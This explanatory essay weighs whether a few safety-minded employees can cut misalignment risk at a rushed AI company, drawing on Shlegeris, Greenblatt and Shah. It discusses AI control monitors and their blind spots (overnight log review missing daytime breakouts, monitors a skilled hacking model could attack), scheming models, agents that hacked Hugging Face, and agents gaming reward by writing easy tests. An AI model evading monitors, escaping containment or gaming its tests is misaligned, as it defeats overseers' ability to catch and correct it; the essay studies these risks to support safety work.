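# Can safety-minded employees do useful work inside a fast-moving AI company, and what do they give up by staying?

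## What is the question, and whom does it concern?

Frontier developers are the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Each employs some people whose main aim, whatever their job title, is to reduce the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. These employees worry most about misalignment, in which an AI system pursues aims its developers did not intend. Some researchers who share this worry think a handful of careful employees can cut the risk substantially, even in a company that builds quickly and gives safety limited weight. Others think such employees achieve little, make the company look more responsible than it is, or would do more good elsewhere.

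### Ten people and four regimes

In January 2025, Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety nonprofit, illustrated the dispute in *Ten people on the inside*. He imagined an AI company with ten employees who are really concerned about catastrophe from misalignment. The company makes a show of caring about AI risk in general but does not take misalignment very seriously, perhaps least of all the danger of "schemers", models that hide their aims until they have a chance to act on them.

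The imagined company, like many startups, is a "do-ocracy", where whoever takes on a piece of work mostly decides how to do it. The ten therefore have a fair amount of freedom but very little political capital, and they cannot make colleagues do anything. The company keeps them because letting them carry on is easier than firing them, so Shlegeris limits them to measures that take few resources and make almost no work for anyone else.

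He sees three jobs for them. They can collect concrete evidence of risk, which might make the company more willing to act. They can install safety measures that make an AI less likely to escape or cause some other serious problem. And they can do alignment research, which tries to get models to pursue the intended aims, in the hope of producing a model that people could defer to with some comfort. He thinks ten such people are much better than none and could substantially reduce the risk from their company, provided they are really thoughtful about it. Several readers of the post doubted that.

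The company's position affects how much depends on the ten employees. If it has a clear lead, Shlegeris wants the more responsible companies behind it to produce safety research that the leader can import. If it is one of several careless companies at about the same level, he wants the ten to focus on preventing a catastrophe at their own company and leave research that benefits everyone to people elsewhere.

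The scenario belongs to one of four regimes that Shlegeris uses to describe how cautious a developer is. The first regime is named after the safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

| Regime | The developer's position | What a safety team can do |
|---|---|---|
| Safety case | It wants less than a 1% chance that its AIs escape in the first year of deployment, and less than 5% if the model tries pretty hard to subvert the safety measures | Hold back a deployment until the evidence meets the standard |
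| Rushed reasonable developer | It shares the concern but is in a huge rush | Get sensible measures adopted, with little time to do them carefully or leave a margin for error |
| Rushed unreasonable developer | It handles safety badly and will spend little effort on it | Run what the team can staff and pay for itself, and ask almost nothing of other teams |
| Existential war | It is fighting for survival and would as soon lose to its own AI as to the enemy | Reduce risk where that does not weaken the war effort |

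Shlegeris spells out the right-hand column only for the rushed unreasonable developer, and the other entries follow from his definitions. The regimes differ mainly in how much speed, money or product quality a company will give up for safety, which is its safety budget. He thinks competitive pressure makes it pretty likely that real developers will not hold themselves to the safety-case standard.

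### Where the developers stood in autumn 2026

There is now some evidence about which regime applies. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, hacked the software company Hugging Face. The incident led to months of argument inside AI companies about how fast they were moving.

AI companies were under clear commercial pressure by September. The Irish Times' *‘Gambling with our lives’* (2026), which drew on interviews with a dozen employees across the companies, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both planned to list their shares within a year. Chinese startups had competitive models, and executives feared antitrust trouble if they agreed with one another to pause. Even so, some staff were pressing top executives to pause development until proper safeguards existed.

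California sued OpenAI in November. The state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, called the Hugging Face hack one of 80 incidents that showed a loss of control, and blamed a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Those are a plaintiff's allegations, though OpenAI itself described the capabilities of frontier models as "rapidly accelerating" in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) on 18 November.

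The same OpenAI post is also the best evidence that safety staff have some say. A model must now pass a safety review before it moves from research to employee use, and another before release. OpenAI wrote that its new requirements slow down releases, and that it had paused internal training and held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, when it needed more time. This is the company's own account, but a company preparing to sell shares has little reason to invent delays.

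Around the start of October, OpenAI fired Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who worked on safety and alignment teams. Balesni had been arguing inside the company that developers should agree not to build models whose reasoning people cannot read. He told the Wall Street Journal that he had discussed the proposal with a board member and a senior executive, in a report carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. OpenAI said it fired the three for breaking its rules on sensitive information. They dispute this, and KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports their view that the company punished them for speaking out or for working with outside researchers. OpenAI also said it agreed with the recommendations they made after leaving. Whichever account of the firings is right, Balesni was able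 to raise his proposal with people near the top of the company, and he lost his job within weeks.

OpenAI now uses the term "safety cases" for one of its new processes, but that alone does not put it in Shlegeris's first regime, which he defines by how unlikely an escape is. On this evidence OpenAI is a rushed developer, and the company and its critics disagree mainly about whether it is a reasonable one. In 2025, however, Shlegeris exempted Anthropic from his advice because he thought many people there would try to put reasonable safety techniques in place.

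### Two questions in one

One reader of Shlegeris's post asked whether it implied that fewer safety people should quit leading companies in protest. Another replied that this depended on whether the concerned staff are effective at all and what they could do instead. Easy, uncontroversial measures might help, but the same people might help more at another company. The second reader did not claim to know the answer and thought it depended on the people.

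An example from outside AI shows the distinction. A retired teacher gives Saturday lessons to ten children at her local school. If she had stayed at home, another volunteer would have taught six of them. Her counterfactual effect, the difference between what happened and what would have happened without her, is therefore lessons for four children. She could instead have taught seven children at a school across town that has no volunteers. Lessons for those seven are her opportunity cost, the value of the best thing she could have done instead. Because seven is more than four, she would help more children by moving, even though she now teaches ten.

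An insider faces the same comparison with worse information, since nobody can observe the company as it would have been without that person. In *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), the careers organisation 80,000 Hours considered the argument for taking a harmful job on the grounds that someone else would do it anyway, and found it weak. A company that offers somebody a job probably expects better work from that person than from the next candidate, and high salaries and fast hiring suggest that companies are short of talent, so an extra hire adds to the total. The same reasoning applies to useful work, so a safety researcher has some counterfactual effect even where plenty of others have applied.

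Safety work can also have negative effects. 80,000 Hours gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, a training method in which people's ratings of a model's answers shape its behaviour. The method helps developers control models, but it has arguably sped up the field, leaving less time to deal with the remaining risks. The organisation guesses that much alignment research still reduces risk on balance, though it says that which research does so is very controversial.

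### The kinds of insider

People in quite different jobs fit the description of a safety-minded insider, and what they can change depends on what they can touch.

Alignment researchers work on training methods and run experiments on models, often before release. According to 80,000 Hours, working inside a company may give them stronger models, more computing power, better experimental infrastructure, more information and stronger collaborators. But alignment is still an unsolved problem. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said this was true of every lab in a Fortune interview reported in Mint's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman says Astra is no existential threat*. Even with every resource and a willing employer, an alignment researcher may have no solution ready for the company to use.

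Safeguards engineers build the protections around a model. They work close to the production system, meaning the model and the software that serves it to users. They use out-of-model filters, which check a model's inputs and outputs and which engineers can change without retraining the model. They also use monitors that track what agents do and sandboxes, closed environments supposed to keep a model off the internet. After the Hugging Face hack, OpenAI extended monitoring to all internal deployments in which models use tools. Safeguards engineers can reduce risk in a system that is already running, but they also create compliance overhead, the extra work a safety measure makes for colleagues who did not ask for it.

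Evaluators test what a model can do and how it behaves. Their reports supply the evidence for launch decisions that somebody else usually makes. David Robinson oversaw the safety reports on 12 of OpenAI's frontier launches and was the lead writer of the report on Astra, its flagship model. For three and a half years, he was about as well placed as an employee can be to put findings on the record. He resigned in autumn 2026 because he thought the company's culture had to change. In his resignation essay, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *The Safety Culture at the Labs is Broken*, Robinson wrote that the AI companies "aren't being nearly careful enough".

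Robinson also led the drafting of OpenAI's current Preparedness Framework, its rules for handling dangerous capabilities. Policy staff write the conditions under which a company should add safeguards or hold a model back, and their work can influence other companies. 80,000 Hours believes that Anthropic's 2023 "responsible scaling policy" influenced OpenAI and Google DeepMind to write similar documents. However, the drafters do not control whether a company keeps to its policy under pressure.

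Security staff protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. 80,000 Hours says this work in particular is probably beneficial regardless of how responsible the company is. Someone who doubts the company's intentions can therefore take a security job with fewer misgivings than most other jobs there.

The question also concerns worried engineers outside any safety team. They may work directly on the product, but the company pays them to make it better, faster or cheaper. 80,000 Hours thinks the vast majority of jobs at frontier developers mainly help the company succeed and speed up AI progress. These engineers can argue with colleagues, though 80,000 Hours advises against taking a job mainly in the hope of changing the culture that way. They can also leave. Robert O'Callahan resigned from Google in 2026 because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster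 and cheaper; Mowshowitz reprinted his note in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*. The threat of such departures gives employees some influence. Rob Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, argues that companies fear their staff will come to see them as "the bad guys", which would make it harder to keep and hire talent.

### How many there are

No reliable headcount of safety staff by company exists. In early 2026 the Bloomberg columnist Parmy Olson asked four developers for figures, and they declined. She turned to Glass.ai, a London business intelligence firm, which searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources. Her column, which Mint ran in India as *Do AI companies care about safety as much as they claim to?*, reports that the firm found 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and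 xAI, out of more than 11,000 employees, or at most 3.4% of the staff. Anthropic employed 119 of them.

OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all called the estimates too low, but none offered a better number. Anthropic objected that safety work runs through all its key teams, which would make any count by job title misleading. The estimates also err in the other direction, because Glass.ai included temporary fellows, bug bounty participants and people who protect users' mental health. Many of these people may have no particular interest in preventing catastrophe.

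*AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* gives a much narrower count, covering only technical safety research. It estimates that OpenAI has 15 full-time researchers and Google DeepMind has 30, out of about 600 in the whole field. The estimates are based on published research agendas and output, so they can easily miss people who build safeguards and publish nothing, and they may lag behind fast-growing companies. Neither count accounts for the departures of autumn 2026.

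The gap between the two counts affects how much difference one more person makes. If a company has 15 people working on the problem, a sixteenth may do work that nobody else was doing. Shlegeris thinks one more person adds far less to the adoption of safety techniques at Anthropic, where many colleagues would try to do the same work. Headcount is only a rough guide to influence, though. Olson notes that one person was the primary author of Anthropic's constitution, the 84-page document that sets out how its Claude models should behave.

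## What could ten concerned employees achieve with cheap measures?

Shlegeris's claim that ten employees could substantially reduce the risk from a careless company rests on four premises:

1. Some leading AI companies will be about as careless as the one he imagines.
2. Ten people can do, on a small scale, the same things that a responsible company would do.
3. The company will tolerate this work as long as it costs little and gets in nobody's way.
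4. Some measures that meet those conditions still cut the risk a lot.

Shlegeris starts from the premise that if very capable AI arrives soon, it's pretty likely that at least some competitive companies will show no more concern about misalignment than this. He worries that AI safety planning focuses too much on a happier case, in which a responsible developer has a substantial lead and therefore time to be careful.

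His colleague Ryan Greenblatt ranked such cases by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025). In Plan A, strong international cooperation gives developers about ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. In Plan C, a leading company uses its lead of two to nine months for safety work. The ten employees are in Plan D, where only a small team inside a company works on the problem, with limited computing power and hardly any support from the rest of the company.

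### What the three jobs involve

Shlegeris gives the ten employees three jobs (evidence, safety measures and alignment research) and says a responsible developer would have basically the same options.

If the ten can show executives evidence of a company model trying to get around its restrictions, the executives may agree to precautions they had refused before. One reader of *Ten people on the inside* pointed out that an irresponsible company might stop the ten from publishing such findings, or from doing the research at all. The same company might also distrust findings from outside. A ban on publishing would do less damage than a ban on the research, because the ten could still show their results to executives.

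Shlegeris specializes in safety measures. Redwood Research works on AI control, a set of techniques meant to stop a model from causing a catastrophe even if it is trying to. Typically, a second model reads the record of an AI agent's actions and passes anything suspicious to a person. Some measures may even please the rest of the company. One reader suggested looking for ones that improve the main product, such as a system that catches jailbreaks, the prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules. Another reader thought that if the situation was too dire for the ten to make things go well, they could at least try to prevent the worst failures.

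Alignment research is the most ambitious of the three, because a model that people could comfortably defer to could take over much of the remaining safety work, which ten people could never finish alone. But the ten do not control how the company trains its main model. Even if they find a better training method, another team with its own deadlines has to adopt it.

### Why a measure contained in one team survives

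Because the ten have so little power, any safety measure they introduce has to be cheap and easy to comply with. Ease of compliance affects which measures last more than cost does.

To find out whether the company's agents are doing anything dangerous, the ten could copy the agents' activity logs every night and have a second model search them for suspicious actions. The team would spend its own mornings sorting out any false alarms, and if its software crashed, the agents would keep working and nobody else would notice. So managers outside the team would have little reason to shut the project down.

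The ten could instead insist that a person approve every risky command before an agent runs it. This would be safer, because a person could stop an action that the nightly search would only find afterwards. But if approvals take five minutes a day from each of 1,000 colleagues, the company loses about 83 hours of work daily, slightly more than the ten work in a day. One project leader with a deadline asks for an exemption, then others do, and the ten lack the political capital to refuse. Shlegeris expects a company like this to roll back anything that makes someone else's workflow harder.

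The limit applies to what colleagues have to do. The ten can make a measure as complicated as they like if they run all of it themselves, but anything tied closely to other people's work will probably have to be very simple. This made Shlegeris more enthusiastic about control research, since many control techniques let a single team take on most of the complexity. But as the example shows, the measures that fit this limit tend to detect trouble after the fact, because those that would block it tend to slow somebody down.

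Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, disputed the premise, saying that almost no useful measure leaves everyone's workflow unchanged. He made a partial exception for monitoring a company's internal use of AI after the fact, which he thought would cause some friction but probably not a lot.

Shah also doubted that ten AI safety researchers picked at random would accomplish much, though he thought a really well-selected group of ten might do something. Shlegeris agreed that at least some of the ten would need serious hustle and political savvy, which he called atypical among AI safety people, though not totally absent. This concession narrows Shlegeris's claim to companies that happen to employ a few people who are both worried and good at getting things done in an organisation.

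The company could also change in ways that shut the ten out. One reader thought management might conclude that people who worry about misalignment cause constant problems, and stop hiring them. The same reader imagined a company that uses AI to automate so much work that a tiny trusted group can build the most advanced system in secret. The ten could then have no monitors on the most important system, even if they had excellent ones on all the others.

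### How much compute could they get?

For an AI safety team, "cheap" mostly means using little compute. Shlegeris sometimes imagines the ten having 3% of the company's compute. Greenblatt, who had persuaded him to raise the figure, explained the reasoning in the comments on *Ten people on the inside*. If the company has around 1,000 researchers, ten are 1%, so a naive guess would give them 1% of the compute. Greenblatt expected them to get somewhat more, because some of what they want is obviously reasonable and people can justify it on several grounds. His examples were monitoring internal use, training a model to give forecasts and advice, and using models to do safety research.

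Shah also started from 1% but lowered it because the ten are not building more capable models, the work that uses the most compute. Their projects are also presumably worth less to the company than its other researchers' work, or those researchers would already be doing them. His estimate was about 0.3%, or closer to 1% for a well-selected group. Another commenter doubted that a careless company would hand over 3%. The commenter thought 3% was probably more compute than OpenAI had promised an earlier safety team and then taken back, which was 20% of the compute it had at the time, spread over four years.

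These percentages are easier to judge in dollars. In May 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company expected to spend $50 billion on compute that year, according to CNA's *OpenAI projects $50 billion spending on computing power this year, Brockman says*. In the filing for its share sale, Anthropic reported compute and infrastructure expenses of $8.945 billion for the first six months of 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026).

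| Share of compute | Where the share comes from | OpenAI, full year 2026 (projected) | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | Shlegeris, at Greenblatt's urging | $1.5 billion | $268 million |
| 1% | Ten researchers out of 1,000 | $500 million | $89 million |
| 0.3% | Shah | $150 million | $27 million |

Even Shah's share would give each of the ten employees $15 million of compute a year at OpenAI. This helps explain why he did not regard the number as very important to the argument. He thinks a team can do useful safety work with 0.3%.

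The OpenAI column is approximate. Hardwareluxx's *OpenAI-Infrastruktur* (2026) notes that Brockman's figure might include reserved capacity and the cost of answering users' requests as well as research. The year's total may also have turned out higher, since CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026) reported in December that OpenAI's spending had surged in the second half of the year.

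If the ten get a share of only the research compute, the amounts are smaller. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) estimates that Anthropic spent at least $5.93 billion of its half-year total on training, research and internal use. Shah's share of that would be about $18 million.

Companies have also grown a great deal since Shlegeris wrote. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September 2026, according to the filing cited in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Ten people are about 0.2% of that, although many of the 5,300 are not researchers. But spending has grown too. Stan (2026) reports in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* that OpenAI told investors in February it planned to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030, and that a company presentation gave a figure of $856 billion by July. She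 warns that the two figures may not cover the same things. If the higher one is right, 0.3% of it is about $2.6 billion between 2026 and 2030.

A careless company may still be reluctant to give the ten their share of compute, because compute is scarce as well as expensive. Anthropic told investors that customers consistently wanted more compute than it had. According to Tom's Hardware's figures, the company had $16.3 billion in sales over six months and spent $2.4 billion on serving customers, so each dollar of compute diverted from customers could cost it nearly $7 in sales. That is an average, and the next dollar of compute might bring in less, but it supports Shah's view that the ten would get less than their headcount suggests.

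Whether a small share of compute is enough depends on what the ten employees use it for. If a monitor needs one-twentieth of the compute of the agent it watches, they could monitor agents that use up to 6% of the company's compute with a 0.3% share, or up to 60% with a 3% share. The lower share would be plenty for experiments, but it could be too small to monitor everything a heavily automated company does.

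### One careless leader, or several careless equals

Shlegeris's advice also depends on how the careless company compares with its rivals. A monitor protects only the company that runs it. Exportable research is safety work that can also help other companies, such as a discovery about how to build better monitors.

If one careless company has a clear lead, its models are likely to become dangerous first, and the world depends on how that company handles them. The companies behind it have weaker models that pose less risk. Shlegeris suggests that responsible companies in this position should maybe prioritize research the leader can adopt over reducing the risk from their own AI. He expects far more concerned people outside the leading company than inside it, and he wants them to help the ten employees inside achieve much more.

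Outside researchers have to design their work for the ten employees who will use it. Those employees have little compute and no authority, so they must be able to install the result without asking much of anyone else. A technique that requires the whole company to change its tools is of little use to them, however well it works at a better-run laboratory. Shlegeris therefore wants researchers to develop low-budget techniques now, before anyone needs them.

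If several careless companies are about equally advanced, any of them could cause a catastrophe, and good defences at one don't reduce the risk from the others. Each company then needs its own insiders to install protections. Research that benefits everyone is less urgent for these insiders, and Shlegeris would leave it to people at other companies, who can experiment on models that are about as strong.

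In autumn 2026 the leading companies looked more like equals. Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that Anthropic had struggled against OpenAI during the summer and then regained the best product on the market with Claude Opus 5.5. Released products are an imperfect guide, since companies can hold stronger models back. One commenter on *Ten people on the inside* observed that companies keep some information about capabilities private, so a company probably finds it hard to tell that a rival is very far ahead. The ten employees can start without knowing whether their company is ahead, because a careless company needs defences either way and they are best placed to install them.

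### Better techniques or a bigger budget

Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* (Shlegeris, June 2026) describes the choice facing people who want more safety. It models a developer that can make its AI safer only by giving up some usefulness, and that will give up only a limited amount. Within that limit, the developer picks the measures that remove the most risk for the usefulness lost.

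For a company in a hurry, one convenient way to define usefulness is how fast the company progresses compared with how fast it would if it ignored the danger from its own AI. A safety measure has a cost of 20 if it harms progress as much as slowing all the company's staff and computers by 20%.

On this model, a person can increase safety in two ways. They can improve safety techniques, so that the company achieves more safety within the same budget. They can also increase the safety budget, so that the company can adopt measures it would otherwise reject, even deciding not to train or release an AI model.

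An invented example shows how the two compare. A company can choose among four measures:

- Measure A costs 0.2% of the company's speed and cuts the remaining risk by 10%.
- Measure B costs 0.5% and cuts the remaining risk by 10%.
- Measure C costs 3% and cuts the remaining risk by 30%.
- Measure D costs 20% and cuts the remaining risk by 50%.

Each measure reduces the risk that remains after the others. Measure A cuts the original risk by 10%, and B cuts the remainder by another 10%, which leaves 81% of the original risk. Adding C leaves about 57%, and then adding D leaves about 28%.

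| Safety budget (% of speed) | Measures the company can afford | Total cost (% of speed) | Cut in risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | 0.7 | 19% |
| 4 | A, B and C | 3.7 | 43% |
| 1, after researchers lower C's cost to 0.3 | A, B and C | 1.0 | 43% |
| 24 | A, B, C and D | 23.7 | 72% |

The third row is the most attractive option for the ten employees. They cannot quadruple the company's safety budget, but they or their allies outside might reduce the risk just as much by finding a cheaper way to do C, which is why research on cheap techniques is worthwhile.

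Measure D alone halves the risk, which is more than A, B and C achieve together, but its cost would have to fall from 20 to 0.3 for it to fit in a budget of 1 alongside A and B. If the most important precautions resemble D, for example because they involve waiting before the company trains or releases a model, better engineering is unlikely to make them cheap enough, so somebody has to persuade the company to spend more.

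The example also overstates what the cheap measures would achieve, because it assumes that they do not overlap. If A and B are two monitors that catch the same kinds of misbehaviour, the second adds much less than 10%. Insiders also lack reliable percentages for real measures, so they have to guess which ones belong in the budget.

### When the company chooses by cost and safety

Shlegeris thinks the model obviously applies to a rushed reasonable developer, which wants the most safety it can get for each unit of speed it gives up. Such a developer might believe, for instance, that a less careful competitor is a year behind and that letting the competitor catch up would be a disaster.

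A perfectly reasonable developer would already have weighed the danger from its own AI against the danger from everyone else's and slowed down by the right amount, so insiders would gain nothing by pressing it to slow down further, and could make things worse. They would help more by giving it better techniques or better information. A campaign for a bigger safety budget makes sense only if the company gives the risk too little weight.

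Shlegeris also points out that a reasonable developer might spend more on safety as it becomes more capable, because each further advance is worth less to it. This could be an argument for working on capabilities, but he thinks the effect is weaker than it first appears because advances spread to competitors through products, new hires, conversations at parties and hacking.

The model can also apply to a company that does not share the insider's concerns. The clearest case is a negotiation in which valuable employees can threaten to quit. The company agrees to accept changes up to some total slowdown, and the employees choose which ones. If they have enough influence to make the company in the example give up 1% of its speed, they will ask for A and B. Because they work there, they are well placed to choose sensibly and to check that the company keeps its word.

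Evidence can also raise the budget, most simply when the company shares the insiders' values but thinks misalignment is less likely. If the insiders convince the company that the risk is higher, it will want to act, and Shlegeris expects it to be grateful for the information. But he thinks the evidence will stay confusing enough for developers to discredit some of the concern.

### When the company is trying to satisfy someone else

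Companies also adopt safety measures because regulators, the public or poorly informed employees want them. A company then looks for the least burdensome measure that will satisfy those people, which may do little about the actual danger. Shlegeris thinks such cases are plausibly more important than the simple negotiation.

Suppose a regulator wants the company in the example to publish an elaborate safety report, which would slow it by 1% and cut the risk by 1%. The company will give up at most 1% of its speed for safety, so it publishes the report and drops A and B. It now gives up slightly more speed than before, but the cut in risk falls from 19% to 1%. If insiders then persuade the company to take the regulator more seriously, it may respond by lengthening the report.

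Pressure from employees can go wrong in the same way. If the company is responding to staff who have not thought through their opinions, it will choose the easiest way to calm them. Insiders can try to direct their colleagues' anger at the right targets, but Shlegeris considers this a clumsy method.

A law could in principle solve the problem by setting a maximum risk of AI takeover per year and letting companies find the cheapest way to meet it. Shlegeris thinks this is pretty implausible. He expects companies to impose a takeover risk of around 10% or 20% a year, and he thinks governments that agreed with him would do something much more drastic than argue over which number to allow. If a law did require companies to show that their risk was below some limit, he would expect their assessments to be wrong. These figures are his guesses, and readers who think the risk is far lower have less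 reason to dismiss such a law.

Redwood Research's post recommends that, under this kind of pressure, people judge a measure partly by its political feasibility, meaning how much effort it takes to get a company to adopt it. That depends on how much the measure demands of the company, but also on whether outsiders can understand the request, who happens to like it, and whether anyone can verify compliance. A demanding measure that the public understands may be easier to get adopted than an undemanding one that only specialists appreciate.

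Shlegeris also prefers techniques that still work when the company installs them without much sincerity, which is one reason he favours AI control over alignment. An outside tester can act as a hostile model and see whether the monitors catch it, but it is harder for an outsider to check whether a model really has the aims its developer intended.

### Why Shlegeris now wants larger sacrifices

In the June 2026 post, Shlegeris still thought it reasonably likely that a small number of employees using cheap techniques would be an important source of risk reduction. But he wrote that he was "less into this theory of change" than in January 2025, and relatively more in favour of pushing companies to make bigger tradeoffs. He left most of his reasons for a later post.

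Employees of AI companies often complain that safety researchers make impractical suggestions, and he and Greenblatt found it healthy to practice looking at the problem as a company would. He now worries that this habit biased his thinking, so that he thought too much about what people can do with little influence and too little about how to cause major changes in how developers handle dangerous AI.

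With a safety budget of 1 and no new techniques, the invented company keeps 81% of its original risk, even if its ten insiders do everything right. With a budget of 24, it keeps 28%. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports Greenblatt's rough estimate of what a much larger effort might achieve in reality. He has written that the world could reduce existential risk from misalignment to 7%, given the political will for international coordination and significant investment in safety. That is one researcher's judgement, and it assumes conditions that no group of employees could create by themselves.

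Progress in AI may also make cheap measures less useful. One reader of the June post warned that people who work on AI control had not sufficiently accounted for how quickly models are getting better at hacking. Many monitors have weaknesses that a skilled model could attack. Companies also fairly often test versions of their models that do not refuse harmful requests, giving them targets to attack under lighter monitoring than usual. The reader feared that better hacking could wipe out many of the gains from these measures. After the Hugging Face hack, this is a serious objection, and it applies most to the measures that the ten employees could introduce most easily, such as overnight log monitoring, which would catch a daytime breakout too late to stop it.

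Larger sacrifices are better only if the company agrees to them, and a company like the imagined one would refuse. The ten could press for D for years without success, whereas they might have A and B running within weeks. They can try for all three, but each argument with management uses up some of the goodwill that protects their quieter work. Cheap measures may also help to win expensive ones. If a monitor catches one of the company's own agents misbehaving, the ten can show that evidence to the people who set the budget.

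## Why is it hard to change a system that is in production?

Shlegeris expects the ten employees to last at the company by choosing measures that don't interfere with anyone else's work. Rohin Shah thinks hardly any such measures exist. He leads the Google DeepMind team that works on the safety and alignment of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that roughly matches people across most intellectual work. In the comments on *Ten people on the inside*, he called this by far his biggest objection. He thought Shlegeris vastly underestimated how complicated production systems are and how many constraints the companies building them face.

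Another commenter agreed, saying that engineers count software that only just works as working and move on to the next job. Anyone who later wants to change it has to offer a benefit that outweighs the risk of breaking it. This is hard for safety staff because nobody notices when their measure prevents an accident, but the system's engineers have to make repairs if the measure breaks something.

### One model and about 100 requirements

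Shah explained the difficulty in more detail in an interview that 80,000 Hours recorded in December 2025. Each version of Gemini, Google DeepMind's main model, has to be a single set of weights that runs on a single serving stack, the software and machines that deliver its answers to users. Shah thought the same weights had to meet probably 100 requirements, such as following instructions, behaving safely, answering quickly and working in several languages.

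The requirements also interact, so changing the training process to improve one can unexpectedly damage others. For instance, if a company trains its model on thousands of examples of refusing to help hackers, the model might start refusing to help a student with homework on network security. It might also get worse at Portuguese, because all the new examples are in English.

Small risks add up quickly when a system has many requirements. Suppose a change has a 1% chance of harming each of 100 requirements, and these chances are independent. The chance that it harms none of them is 0.99^100, or about 37%. Each team responsible for one requirement sees a change that is 99% safe, but the chance that it harms at least one requirement is about 63%. If the company puts three such changes into the same release, the chance that all three are harmless falls to about 5%.

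Nobody has measured the 1%, and the chances are probably not independent. If harms tend to occur together, a change is more likely to do no damage, but one that goes wrong harms several things at once. Either way, the company has good reason to test even a small change against everything the model is supposed to do.

### Getting one change into the model

"Myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval", a technique published by Shah's own team, gives an idea of the work involved. It addresses a way that an AI agent can cheat when writing software, by first writing tests that are easy to pass and then writing poor code that passes them. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the reward for passing the tests also strengthens the earlier decision to write easy ones. With the team's technique, an overseer scores each step separately by how useful it is likely to be later. The agent is no longer rewarded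 for writing easy tests when its code passes them, so it has no incentive to set up the cheat, even if the overseer would never have spotted it. The team showed that this works on existing language models, and Shah thought companies could plausibly use it.

Suppose a safety researcher at a large developer wants to use this method in the next version of the company's main model. She first has to find out who owns the relevant part of the training. One team may run the reinforcement learning, another the coding product, and a third may control the budget for human reviewers. Her method is not among any team's goals for the quarter, and each can reasonably ask her to get the others' agreement first.

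She also has to know how the company calculates rewards, which tasks it trains on and when the next training run starts, and the people who know are busy. Shah wrote that he meant this kind of thing when he said that useful measures make somebody's work harder.

Next she tests the method on a small model. She has to build an evaluation that measures cheating, without tuning the method so closely to that evaluation that it works nowhere else. The test will also show her the method's drawbacks. For a coding task with 20 steps, the overseer gives 20 scores instead of one at the end, and Shah said the method needs a lot more human input. The method may also hold the model back, because an overseer can mark down a brilliant step that it does not understand. Shah speculated that the method would improve current models overall.

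Then she checks the other requirements for regressions, which are things that work less well than they did before the change. Test results vary from run to run, so even a harmless change will appear to fail some tests. If each of 100 tests gives a false alarm 2% of the time, she can expect two false alarms, and she has to investigate both before anyone will believe they are false. If she finds a real regression, she has to change the method and test it again.

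After that, she needs to get her change into a launch. Shah said that companies try to keep launch schedules as short as possible, and that his team can push back when it needs more time, but not indefinitely. Because each safety change takes so long, the company can make only a few at once, and hers has to compete with other people's good ideas.

She probably cannot force a change. Shah's own team only advises. If he thinks something is wrong with a model, he goes to his manager, Anca Dragan, who at the time of the interview helped lead post-training, the later stages of Gemini's training. If Dragan agrees, she can raise it one level higher and recommend against the launch, but Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, can overrule them both. An employee can use that route to object to a dangerous model, but it is less suited to asking for a better training method in a model that everyone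 else considers safe enough.

Finally, somebody has to maintain the change. Shah said that small differences in post-training can have big effects on a model's tendency to misbehave, so a fix that worked in one version may fail in the next. If the researcher leaves and nobody takes over, her change is an obvious one to remove for an engineer who wants to save reviewers' time. She can protect her work by getting her evaluation added to the tests that every model must pass. Google DeepMind already checks before each launch whether a model will do things like help write suicide notes or incite violence, and holds the model back if the results are bad enough. Once the tests cover a behaviour, other teams have to preserve it too. But every extra test takes time before a launch, so she would have to argue for adding hers as well.

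### Putting a filter around the model

The researcher could leave the training alone and add a filter outside the model. A second model would read the tests and code the agent produced and warn the user if the tests looked too easy. One team could build this, try it on old conversations and switch it off if it caused trouble. Shah said that most of his company's tools for reacting to problems after a launch leave the weights unchanged, because the weights have to satisfy the most constraints. Engineers can aim a filter at particular prompts or problems and update it much more easily than the weights.

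A filter still affects a few requirements, because it can slow down answers, cost money and raise false alarms. But if it has a 1% chance of harming each of five requirements, the chance that it harms none is about 95%, compared with 37% for the change to training.

But the filter fails when the second model cannot detect a cheat, such as a test that is too easy, whereas the training method can prevent cheats that no overseer would notice. The filter also leaves the agent's tendency to cheat in place, so the problem returns wherever somebody runs the model without the filter. Shah said more generally that filters will not solve everything. A sensible insider might therefore install a filter quickly and spend the following months trying to change the training.

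### Why Shah tells outsiders to assume apathy

Shah told 80,000 Hours that people who worry about AI would do better to think of the companies as apathetic than as adversaries, as many of them do now. He believes that some people there do care, and he pointed out that DeepMind has paid for an AGI safety team since well before he joined, although it did not have to. But the staff are busy and can make only a few of the many possible safety improvements at any time, so a company that cares can seem indifferent to an outsider whose proposal is not one of those few.

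If executives oppose a measure, its supporters need some power over them, such as a law or a threat to resign, but if the executives are merely busy, a nearly finished proposal may be enough. Shah advises people to set out exactly what the company needs to do and why it will not hurt any of the other requirements.

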